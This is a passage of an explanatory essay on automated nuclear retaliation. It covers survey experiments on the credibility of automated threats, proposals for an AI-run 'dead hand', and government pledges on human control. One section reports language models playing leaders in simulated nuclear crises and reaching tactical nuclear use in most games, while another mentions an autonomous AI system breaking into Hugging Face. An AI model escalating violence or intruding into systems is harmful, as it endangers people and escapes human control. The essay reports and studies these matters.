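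Automating the threat raised the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points compared with the human-controlled threat. Twenty per cent of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the human-controlled one. Support for crossing it was between 42 and 47 per cent in both groups, a difference of at most about five points, so some of the extra strong opposition must have come from people who would otherwise have been undecided or mildly opposed.

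The researchers also predicted that automation would harm Russia by making people see it as more dangerous, want more military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament. They found no significant difference in any of these between the two nuclear threats. Attitudes to Russia were already so hostile after any nuclear threat that automation could hardly worsen them. But people who read the automated threat put the chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon by mistake more than 13 points higher than those who read the other nuclear threat.

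In February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz ran a second study with about 1,060 new participants. They removed the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, since a real system might include an override. This made the test harder because the two threats were now more alike. On the four-step scale from the first section, the automated threat might now be a machine with a human veto, whereas in the first study it was a machine acting alone.

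People still found the automated threat more credible and expected more accidents. The difference in their willingness to cross the line was in the predicted direction but no longer statistically significant.

### Results from Members of Parliament

In October 2024 the polling company YouGov put the scenario to 117 MPs, whose party membership roughly matched that of the House of Commons. Because the sample was small, the researchers asked every MP about all three threats. They presented the ambiguous threat first and then the other two in random order, using the wording from the second study.

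MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent after the ambiguous threat, 38.5 per cent after the human-controlled one and 39.1 per cent after the automated one. The last two figures are too close to show any effect of automation. Yet MPs' support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated.

| Automated threat compared with human-controlled threat | 800 citizens, 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
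|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower | No significant difference | About nine points lower |
| Expected chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

Automation made the threat both more believable and more effective only in the first study, which had the starkest wording. The nine-point difference among 117 MPs is a net change of ten or eleven people. If automation had no effect, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance would be about 1 per cent according to the draft and about 2 per cent according to the published paper. Either figure is respectable, but a result that depends on so few people needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

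The size of the effect on MPs also depends on the measure. Support for crossing the line was 13.3 points lower under the automated threat than under the ambiguous one. Automation accounts for about two-thirds of that difference, and the explicit mention of nuclear weapons accounts for the rest. On the full seven-point scale, automation accounts for about a third of the difference in the average (0.18 of 0.56 points).

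The published paper moves most of the material on ambiguous threats to an appendix, but its main findings on automation match the draft's. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), their August article for the website War on the Rocks, gives the public's increase as "over 13 percentage points" instead of 12.3. It mentions a sample of over 1,000 citizens, so the figure may come from the second study, though the article does not say so. It also describes the public as that much "more likely to believe" Russia would launch, which could suggest that 13 more people in every hundred changed their minds, whereas the paper's 12.3 points are a difference between average estimates of the probability.

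### Why would MPs back down without believing the threat more?

According to the theory of commitment, people give way to an automatic threat because they think it is more likely to be carried out. The MPs gave way to the automatic threat slightly more often, but they did not think it more likely to be carried out. Even in the first public study, greater belief in the threat accounted for only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on opposition to crossing the line.

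Schwartz and Horowitz say that MPs may have been less confident in their estimates for the automated threat, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer, and that this uncertainty may have made them more cautious. The researchers compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God in case the alternative is eternal damnation. But the same reasoning would apply just as well to the human-controlled threat, which MPs thought had a 38.5 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use.

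Uncertainty alone is also not a reason to choose differently. Suppose one MP is sure the chance of nuclear use is 39 per cent, while another thinks it is equally likely to be 9 or 69 per cent. Both estimates average 39 per cent, so if the MPs care only about expected results, they should make the same decision. Uncertainty could still explain a different choice if MPs dislike not knowing the odds, as many people do, but the experiment did not measure how confident they were.

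The other explanation is political. An MP who wants to avoid a war could find it easier to tell voters that Britain faced an unprecedented machine than that it gave in to an ordinary threat from Putin. If this is right, an automated threat can work by giving the other side an excuse to back down, even if it convinces no one that retaliation is more likely. The excuse would presumably become less useful as such threats became familiar.

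### Does fear of an accident help the threat?

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents may also help the side making the threat, as it does in brinkmanship, but this is doubtful in their scenario. By Myerson's rule, a threat deters only to the extent that punishment is more likely after a provocation than without one. In the first study, automation raised the expected chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line and raised the expected chance of mistaken use by over 13 points if NATO did not, so the difference between the two did not grow.

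The MPs' averages allow a fuller comparison.

| | Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Chance of mistaken use if it does not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-controlled threat | 38.5% | 26.3% | 12.2 points |
| Automated threat | 39.1% | 28.2% | 10.9 points |

Taken at face value, these estimates imply that Britain has slightly less reason to hold back when the threat is automated than when a human controls it. The changes are too small to be significant, so it is safer to conclude that automation made no difference on this measure. The risk of an accident would give NATO a reason to back down if Russia would then switch the machine off, but respondents were not told that it would. Few people subtract one probability from another when answering a survey, and a frightened person may become cautious without calculating anything.

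### What the experiments can show

People answering a survey do not have to live with the war or surrender they choose, and most MPs would not make the decision in a real crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that governments pay attention to public opinion. They cite an experiment in which members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it. They also cite a review of 162 experiments run on both the public and political elites, which found effects in the same direction for both groups more than 98 per cent of the time. The review supports using public samples in general, but in this case the effect on credibility appeared in both public samples and not among the MPs.

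Asking the same MPs about each threat also has a drawback, because they can see what changed between two nearly identical scenarios and may guess which answer the researchers expect. But people like to be consistent, which would make the difference between their answers smaller. Schwartz and Horowitz point to methodological research that found little sign of people adjusting their answers to suit researchers. Other research found that asking the same people repeatedly gave similar results to asking separate groups, with standard errors 20 to 58 per cent smaller.

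A more serious problem is that the automated and human-controlled threats differed in more ways than who would make the decision. People who read the automated threat also learned that Russia had built a system, connected it to sensors and turned it on. These signs of determined preparation might make any threat more believable. Separating the effect of automation from the effect of preparation would require a human-controlled version that describes equally elaborate preparations but ends with an officer waiting for Putin's order.

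The scenario also differs greatly from the one for which governments have considered dead-hand systems, because Putin is alive throughout and can still communicate with his forces. The experiments therefore test whether automation can make up for doubts about the will to retaliate (w in the earlier arithmetic), not about the chance that somebody can give the order (c). The threat is also meant to protect an invasion, and a conventional military response to that invasion would trigger it. A threat to answer a nuclear attack on Russia itself would be much easier to believe without a machine, so automation might add less credibility.

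Russia had a harder time frightening people in this scenario because Britain has an obligation to Estonia and nuclear weapons of its own, and because Putin had already made nuclear threats over Ukraine without acting on them. Russia's history with Perimeter and its willingness to accept enormous losses in Ukraine made it easier. Schwartz and Horowitz consider the test fair on balance, but it covers one imagined crisis in one country, and they say that others should test whether the results hold outside a crisis.

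The scenario's most artificial feature is the confirmation from British and American intelligence. Real governments would seldom have such clear evidence, and its presence may have made the automated threat more convincing than it would be in practice. Even so, MPs put the chance of nuclear use at only 39 per cent. If they had fully accepted that a working machine was on and that nobody would override it, they should have answered close to 100 per cent. They may have doubted the technology or the intelligence, or thought that Putin would switch the machine off once NATO defied the threat.

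### Automation as a signal in war games

In a war game, people make a series of decisions against opponents, while survey respondents only give a reaction. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an exploratory RAND study by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, used a war game to examine how AI and autonomous weapons might affect conventional conflicts. Players could adjust their weapons' level of autonomy, and they changed the settings during the conflict to signal resolve and commitment. They thought of using automation as a threat on their own, whereas Schwartz and Horowitz had told people that a threat was automated.

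The speed of the autonomous systems also led to escalation the players did not intend. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals deterrence depends on, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. They also found that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones. A possible reason is that an enemy who attacks a crewed ship must expect anger over the deaths, while a government can more easily ignore the loss of a drone.

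One exploratory game cannot show how often real commanders would do the same, and it did not involve nuclear weapons. An autonomy setting is also a weak commitment, because whoever raises it can lower it. If the setting exists only in software, the enemy may not be able to see it.

### Proving that the machine is real

The owner of an automatic device has to convince an enemy that the device exists, that it is on, and that nobody can quietly switch it off, all without revealing how to defeat it. Schwartz and Horowitz think states would be very unlikely to share the program, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Even sharing it would prove little, since the owner could show inspectors one program and run another after they left.

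The absence of an off switch is especially hard to prove, because testing the sensors and rockets cannot rule out a secret override. An enemy has good reason to suspect one, since political leaders dislike giving up control and would want a way to stop a mistaken launch. It may also expect a leader with a hidden override to use it to stop the retaliation after an attack.

According to Schwartz and Horowitz, several things could make a government's claim to have an automated retaliation device more believable. A leader who announces the device in public stakes his reputation on it. The enemy's spies may find evidence of it or intercept messages about it. The claim is also more plausible if the government is losing a war and ready to gamble, or if it is an autocracy that does not trust its officers, as may be true of North Korea.

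Reputation is a weaker guarantee for automated threats than for ordinary ones. A leader who promises to retaliate and does not has visibly backed down, but if an automatic device fails to fire, he can blame a fault. Intelligence is better evidence that the device is on, because the owner does not completely control what the enemy learns. Yet an enemy who can find this out may also be able to find out when the device is off, and how to deceive or disable it.

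### Bluffing and partial belief

These difficulties make bluffing tempting. A state that falsely claims to have an automatic device may gain some of the deterrence without paying for the device or risking a false trigger. If other states expect this, they will discount all such claims, including true ones. Schwartz and Horowitz add that a state would find it harder to convince others later if it were caught lying, and easier if its claims proved true.

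They also reply that the enemy need not be certain the machine is on, since seeing a reasonable chance of it may be enough to make the enemy consider backing down. The earlier arithmetic supports this for a cautious attacker, such as the one that stood to gain 10 and lose 100, whose threshold was a 9.1 per cent chance of retaliation. Suppose that ordinary forces provide a 5 per cent chance of retaliation, and that the machine, if real, would certainly fire. This attacker will hold back if it thinks the chance that the machine is real is more than about 4.3 per cent. An attacker that stood to gain 50 and lose 100 would have to think the chance was about 30 per cent.

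But the owner's announcement may not raise the attacker's estimate even to 4.3 per cent. Suppose the cautious attacker starts with an estimate of 2 per cent, and any state with a machine would announce it. If every state without a machine would make the same announcement, the estimate stays at 2 per cent and the attack goes ahead. If only a quarter of them would bluff, the estimate rises to about 7.5 per cent, which is enough to deter the attack. The announcement deters this attacker as long as fewer than about 45 per cent of states without a machine would bluff.

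The surveys only indirectly support the claim about partial belief. MPs plainly did not believe that the machine was sure to fire, yet some were still more willing to back down. However, all respondents had read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the machine, so the surveys do not measure how people would react to an unverified claim. A natural next experiment would compare confirmed, disputed and unconfirmed machines.

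*Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations that CSIS, a Washington think tank, held in early 2023 to see how people react when they are unsure how far a rival great power has adopted AI. The simulations were designed as a randomised trial. Different levels of AI capability had no observable effect on the players' strategies, and players generally tried to combine diplomatic, economic and other means whatever the level. The rival had not announced a machine that would launch nuclear weapons, so the result does not contradict Schwartz and Horowitz, but it suggests that a vague suspicion of automation may change very little.

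If an enemy already holds back because it suspects that a dead-hand system exists, building one adds no deterrence and creates the risk of a false trigger. The defender would do better to leave the enemy uncertain, as long as the enemy's spies could not establish that there was no system. But the enemy might respond to the rumour by building a real system of its own.

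## What would AI change if it controlled retaliation?

The best-known public proposal for a dead hand run by AI is the 2019 article *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both worked in nuclear education for the US Air Force. They feared that a US president might soon have too little time to answer a nuclear attack.

### The argument from shrinking time

Lowther and McGiffin argued that newer weapons would leave a president even less time to respond than ballistic missiles do. They quoted a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile, which can fly at five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive undetected and wreck parts of American NC3 before the main attack.

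They saw four possible responses:

- build forces that can absorb a surprise attack, for example by moving missiles around on roads and railways
- strike first when intelligence shows that an enemy is about to attack
- place missiles close to Russia and China, so that both face the same danger and agree to arms control
- base NC3 on AI

Under the AI option, the president would decide in peacetime how to answer different kinds of attack. The system would then detect an attack, choose one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin stressed that this went well beyond Perimeter, because the system "would determine the response based on its own assessment of the inbound threat". It would therefore respond to warning of an attack with no further human decision, whereas Perimeter required explosions and then, on the most likely account, action by its duty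 officers.

The article was more hesitant than its title. It said that AI might relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree", and that a learning system would be hard to build because nuclear war, unlike the board game Go, cannot be played repeatedly to learn from. After a wave of criticism, Lowther (2019) complained in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that critics had made a straw man of the article, which offered AI as one of four options. But he kept his position on AI. He expected its limits to shrink and objected that sceptics demanded perfection from machines when people make mistakes all the time.

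### Manual and automatic modes

About five years after the first article, Lowther and McGiffin gave more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. Soon after an election, the new president would work through a range of possible first strikes with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, software would process warning data faster and show the president which of those responses best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, the software would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the chosen response on its own. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the enemy it was on.

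Lowther and McGiffin oppose using a general AI to control retaliation. They want separate algorithms for narrow tasks, such as judging whether an infrared signal comes from a missile. Several algorithms of different design would do each task, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

Requiring the algorithms to agree would cut false alarms, but it would also make the machine easier to stop. Suppose three algorithms each recognise 95 per cent of real attacks and their errors are independent. All three will recognise about 86 per cent of attacks. In the other 14 per cent, a person has to decide within the few minutes that Lowther and McGiffin consider too short. An enemy could prevent agreement by confusing just one algorithm. The algorithms may also share errors if they read the same satellite data or learned from the same simulated attacks.

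In the automatic mode of Lowther and McGiffin's design, software would decide whether an attack was under way and which of the president's orders applied to it, although they maintain that the design gives AI no "decision-making authority". If the president had planned for ten missiles aimed at silos and for two hundred aimed at cities, and sixty were approaching a mixture of both, the response would depend on how an engineer had defined the closest match between an attack and a planned scenario.

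The proposal was a response to the fear of a surprise attack, but the crisis switch would keep the machine in manual mode until a crisis began. The machine would not retaliate automatically if an attack came with no crisis beforehand.

### What the critics answered

O'Brien (2019) argued in *Whither Skynet* that Russia's new weapons had made little difference. On a long flight, the Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it would give more warning. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo could hit a port but could not reach Strategic Command's base in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines could strike Washington with little warning, but that had been true for decades. He thought Russia had built its new weapons mainly to get past American missile defences.

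He is convincing about the glider and the torpedo. His point about cruise missiles shows only that the danger is old, and it can still be serious. But stealthy cruise missiles are a poor argument for an AI dead hand, because the system has to detect an attack before it can respond, and faster software doesn't help if the sensors miss the missiles.

O'Brien also doubted that the machine would have reliable data. Before a crisis, an enemy has a strong incentive to feed American sensors misleading information. Once fighting starts, it may destroy the sensors and the networks that connect them. A Go program always has the exact position of every stone, but a nuclear command system would have to determine whether a silent satellite was broken, jammed or destroyed. People would find this hard too, and O'Brien saw no sign that a computer would do better. A machine that tolerated enough unclear data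 to avoid false alarms might miss a real attack.

He added that nobody can hold a computer accountable, quoting an IBM training document from the 1970s. This objection is weaker against Lowther and McGiffin's design, because people could hold the president responsible for choosing the responses and switching the machine on. It is stronger when the machine does something that neither the president nor its designers foresaw.

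O'Brien's alternatives were mobile command posts, backup communications, letters of last resort and in-flight refuelling for the president's aircraft. All of them would make it more likely that a human could give an order and forces could receive it. Horowitz made the related point to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a country whose forces can survive an attack can tolerate some loss of warning time, because it can still retaliate later (Field 2019, *Strangelove redux*).

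Lowther and McGiffin had anticipated this, pointing out that relying on a second strike means accepting the deaths of many Americans in the first. But automatic retaliation could not stop missiles already in flight. It would save lives mainly by deterring the attack, and American submarines already make such an attack extremely dangerous for the attacker.

### A fixed rule or a learned model

Kahn's imaginary computer followed a fixed rule to fire after five explosions. Most current AI uses learned models instead. Developers adjust a very large number of numerical settings until the model's outputs fit a set of examples, rather than writing the conditions by hand. A learned model might estimate the probability of an attack from many sensors' data, and the machine would fire if the estimate passed a chosen level.

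Such a model could take account of evidence that is awkward to put into a rule. The arithmetic is easiest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if there is an attack than if there is none. In the earlier example, an alarm from two independent sensors was about 99 per cent likely to be real, which is odds of about 98 to 1. A fixed rule that requires both sensors would fire in that case.

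Now suppose that the warning system reports only five missiles, the enemy's bombers are on the ground and its leaders are appearing in public as usual, and that this combination is a hundred times as likely without an attack as with one. The odds of an attack fall to about 1 to 1, and a cautious model would wait. Petrov reasoned in much this way in 1983. A learned model might therefore reject some false alarms that a simple rule would accept.

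But somebody has to supply the figure of one hundred. No country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another, so, as Horowitz told Field, developers would have to train a warning model entirely on simulated attacks. If the true figure were ten, the attack would be about 91 per cent likely to be real, and if it were a thousand, about 9 per cent. The model's estimate would therefore depend on its designers' guess about how a nuclear war would begin. If they guessed that bombers would take off first, an enemy who knew this would keep its bombers on the ground to avoid detection.

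Learned models also tend to do worse when the data differ from their training examples, and they can assign high confidence to wrong answers. A model trained in peacetime on data from intact sensors might be useless in a war that had already disabled half of them. Fixed rules fail in unfamiliar conditions too, as in 1960, when the rising moon set off a missile warning. But an engineer can read a rule and look for other things that might satisfy it, which is harder to do with a learned model.

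An enemy can deliberately make conditions unfamiliar. Researchers have often shown that carefully calculated changes to an image, which people hardly notice, can make a model misclassify it. Doing this to a satellite's view of a missile field would be difficult, but altering data on the way to the computer might be easier. An enemy could also gradually shape the data used to train the model. Lowther and McGiffin suggest training algorithms on the abundant data that American warning systems already collect. Russia creates some of those data whenever it tests a missile or moves its forces, so it could repeat a pattern harmlessly for years and then attack under cover of it. People can be deceived this way too, as when Egypt's repeated exercises helped to hide its preparations for crossing the Suez Canal in October 1973.

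Finally, developers often cannot explain why a learned model produced a particular output, which makes the model hard to certify as safe and the threat less clear. An enemy can tell what would set off a system triggered by five explosions, but not one triggered "whenever the model is sufficiently confident". This vagueness does avoid Myerson's objection to clear triggers, because a learned model might respond to a series of small steps that no rule forbade. But it might equally respond to a step that the enemy had thought was safe.

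### A machine that can judge may decline to fire

Automation strengthens a threat by removing the chance to reconsider before retaliating. An AI system that can judge whether an alarm is real, who caused it and what response would be proportionate may also be able to judge that retaliation is pointless, which could weaken the threat.

Schwartz and Horowitz say that a computer would not consider this unless programmed to do so. That is true of a fixed rule but doubtful for a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Such a model learns from enormous amounts of human writing and then goes through further training meant to discourage harmful answers, so it could learn to hesitate without anyone programming it to.

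A capable system might also be open to argument. If it could read messages, it could learn that an explosion was an accident or that a surviving minister had agreed to a ceasefire, which Perimeter's sensors could never detect. But the enemy could also send it messages, claiming that a rogue officer had launched the missiles and was under arrest, or warning that any reply would bring a second attack on the surviving cities. Some of these claims might be true. A system that accepts messages therefore loses the advantage Schelling saw in being unreachable.

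Designers could block the messages and fix the response in advance. This would make the commitment firm again, but the system would have the same faults as a doomsday machine, such as firing after an accident that met its conditions.

A compromise, better than either extreme, is to use the model to assess the facts and a rule to determine the response. Lowther and McGiffin's second version comes close to this. The enemy would then concentrate on making the model get the facts wrong. Since the attacker chooses how to attack, deterrence depends on how well the model performs against the kind of attack it handles worst, and its average performance may be misleading.

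Suppose a simple machine would answer a real attack 90 per cent of the time. Adding a model that blocks nine in ten false triggers and one in twenty justified launches lowers this to 85.5 per cent. That looks like an excellent trade unless the model is much worse at recognising one kind of attack. If it wrongly dismisses 80 per cent of attacks that involve a few missiles from a submarine of uncertain nationality, for example, an enemy who discovers this could attack that way and face only an 18 per cent chance of retaliation. That would still deter an attacker who stood to gain 10 and lose 100, but not one who stood to gain 50 and lose 100, because deterring the second attacker takes a chance of retaliation above 33 per cent.

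### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London examined how language models behave when they play national leaders in a nuclear crisis. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

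The two fictional states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology, while the other had a larger army and a leader who took more risks. On each turn, a model wrote an assessment of the situation and forecast what its opponent would do. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides chose at the same time from thirty options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models received descriptions of the options but not their numerical ranks.

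Payne also included accidents. An action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into something more violent, and only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of forty turns, and twelve had a deadline in the scenario.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, open-ended | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
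| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% of games | 64% | 79% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, which lasted forty turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

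The 95 per cent figure probably overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons. The scale ranks threatening a strategic nuclear attack above using tactical nuclear weapons, so a game could count towards the total because of a threat alone. In one game, Claude's stated reason for choosing that threat was that it stayed "below actual nuclear use". Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because accidents pushed less extreme choices to the top of the scale. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

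GPT-5.2's results are the most relevant to retaliation. In open-ended games, it signaled restraint and acted accordingly. Its opponents came to rely on this, kept advancing, and won every game against it, even though GPT-5.2 had the stronger nuclear force. When a deadline approached, it escalated sharply and won six of eight games. Payne suspects that the restraint came from training meant to make the model's answers harmless, but he notes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

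A government that tested such a model only in slow crises would conclude that the model was too reluctant to deter anyone. If it tested the model only against deadlines, it might conclude the opposite. An enemy with access to the model would look for the conditions in which the model held back.

The game's scoring makes the high rates of escalation hard to interpret. On each turn, the side that had taken the more escalatory action gained territory, generally in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. The models' explanations of their moves referred to how much territory they held. The game treated all-out war as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn, so a side that launched everything alone could win. A side that made a concession would normally have lost territory. A model that escalated may simply have been playing the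 game well, so its choices are poor evidence of how it would act if real cities were at stake.

The sample was also small, and because each deadline came with its own scenario, Payne could not fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. He did not have human players play the same games, but he cites an earlier comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

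All three companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently. Even tests of the newest ones would not show what a deployed system would do, because a military would train it for the task, restrict its options and connect it to other equipment. Payne says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Both leaders also stayed in command throughout his games, so no model had to decide whether to retaliate after its government had been destroyed, which is the situation for which governments build dead hands.

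### AI that advises instead of launching

AI can influence a nuclear decision without controlling the missiles. John Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that this danger gets too little attention. He saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or its formal decision procedures, but he thought AI was almost certain to enter neighbouring systems.

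The US Air Force alone owns more than a hundred NC3 systems, and many conventional sensors and intelligence networks send them information. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports of troop movements. That summary might then go into a wider assessment, and a sentence from the assessment might appear in the president's briefing. By then, perhaps nobody would know that AI had shaped it. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. The people who receive the briefing would then know where to look for mistakes, though disclosure alone would not correct them.

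US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, already uses AI. In March 2025 its head told senators that AI would "remain subordinate" to human authority, Shanahan reports. A year later his successor called AI and machine learning "integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help interpret large streams of data, according to Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The two statements are compatible, but neither makes clear whether the software affects missile warning or the options that a president would see.

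There are good reasons to use AI in this way. O'Brien, who rejected an AI dead hand, recalled that American intelligence had photographed the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a naval base known for storing nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, American commanders were planning to bomb and invade the island. Software that linked the photographs in time could have warned them that nuclear warheads were probably in Cuba.

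Faster processing could also give a president longer to think. In Blair's schedule, warning teams report about three minutes after a satellite first detects a missile. If software did their work in one minute, the president would have about nine minutes to deliberate instead of seven. This would help only if officials left the extra minutes to the president.

### When a human decision becomes a formality

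Lowther and McGiffin's manual mode belongs to the first of the four steps, in which a person decides and machines transmit the decision, but in practice it could be much closer to automation. The president would hear that missiles were arriving and see on a screen the response he or she had chosen months earlier, when there was time to think. The president could accept that response with one word, but rejecting it would mean overruling both the software and the earlier judgement within a few minutes.

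In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, the physicist Herbert Lin (2025) identified the same weakness in the phrase "human in the loop". He asked what the phrase would mean if the president's only information came from screens driven by GPT, and whether it covers only the final decision to launch or also the assessment of warnings and the recommendations. A president who sees only the software's conclusions has the legal right to refuse a launch but very little basis for doing so.

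Automation bias makes this worse. Field describes a study of pilots who said they would not trust an automated report of an engine fire without other evidence. In a simulator they trusted it anyway, and afterwards they reported having seen supporting evidence that was never there. A president who reacted the same way would sincerely believe they had checked the warning.

The options shown to commanders also matter. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that algorithms may give commanders under pressure lists of responses that leave out more creative solutions. A list of five strikes makes waiting look like a failure to choose. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, suggests that decision-support systems may push nuclear decision-makers towards aggression. A well-designed system could instead encourage restraint, for example by always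 showing the reasons to doubt an alarm and how many submarines would survive if the president waited.

AI could also indirectly make automation more tempting. Shanahan warns that states may use AI to find mobile missile launchers and submerged submarines, the weapons that let a country wait before retaliating. If an enemy could reliably track them, their owner would have more reason to fire early and to remove humans from the process.

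### Would leaders ever give up the decision?

A Vox article concluded that, by all indications, nobody is trying to build an AI-run doomsday machine. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* likewise rejects the fear that AI will start a nuclear war. That fear has become common enough that it helped move the Doomsday Clock, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' symbol of global danger, to 85 seconds to midnight.

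There are good reasons to hold this view. Political leaders guard their authority over nuclear weapons closely, and Marshal Akhromeyev reportedly refused an automatic trigger even when the Soviet Union feared a decapitation strike. Lowther and McGiffin themselves concede that it may seem implausible that a president would agree to choose responses in advance.

However, a leader can give up much control without meaning to build a doomsday machine. North Korean law already provides for automatic retaliation, and players in the war games described earlier tended to favour automation when they learned that hackers might disrupt their nuclear command. Lowther warned that competition with Russia and China might one day force the United States to adopt technology that its leaders now rule out, but he offered no evidence that either country was building such a system. Even if leaders keep the launch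 decision, as the sceptics expect, they may rely on AI for nearly everything they know when they make it.

### What governments have promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise, telling other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and advice, though the promise does not mention AI. Shanahan notes that a draft of a later American declaration on military AI contained similar language, but the final version did not mention nuclear weapons.

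On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was important because China had not joined the 2022 statement. However, the agreement was not binding, and it covered the decision but not the information used to make it.

The next month Congress adopted a statement of policy in the annual defence act that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The statement is law but attaches no penalty. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability as the military adopts AI. Congress had not passed either by late November, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

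The UN General Assembly went further in December 2025 with Resolution 80/23. According to *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, an article on the Russian news site Pravda.Ru, the resolution calls for exclusively human control of nuclear command systems and opposes letting AI start a strike. The article also says that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution and that these states objected to its vague language, though Pravda.Ru is not a strong source. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind governments.

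Donald Trump and Xi reached a new understanding on military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The main account comes from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said on television the next day that both leaders agreed AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

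| Date | Who | What people must control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Policy statement that does not mention AI |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Non-binding statement |
| December 2024 | US Congress | The execution of a president's decision | Statement of policy in law |
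| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Nuclear command systems | Non-binding, reportedly without support from nuclear-armed states |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi | "Major military actions" | Known from officials' and state media accounts |

The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of weapon than the Lima statement, and a nuclear launch is a major military action. But Bessent's wording, that no major operation should begin "without a human being involved", may require less of that person. A president who had chosen the responses in advance and then switched Lowther and McGiffin's machine to automatic could claim to have been involved. That machine would be much harder to reconcile with the 2022 promise, because no person would control the assessment of the attack or the order to fire.

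The Arms Control Association considers the principle of a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or on any way to hold each other to it. Some governments have made individual commitments, but Russia, which apparently still operates Perimeter, has not.

Checking such promises would be difficult, because a government cannot easily prove that its system has no hidden automatic mode. Satellites can count silos but cannot inspect software. Inspectors might be able to confirm that a missile will not launch until two people turn keys by hand, if a nuclear state ever let them look, but they still would not know whether a person or an AI had written the warning that led the crew to turn the keys.

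## Could automated retaliation deter attacks that are cheap to make?

Most promises to keep people in control concern nuclear weapons, and existing forces already give states strong reasons not to start a nuclear war. Automation might do more to deter cheap attacks, which cost so little relative to the harm they do that many people can attempt them. Most examples are cyberattacks, such as a criminal gang locking a hospital's files from another continent and demanding a ransom.

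AI seems to be making attacks even cheaper. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face concluded in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that such tools make it cheaper to run "a broad, patient, multi-stage campaign".

### The case for a machine that always answers

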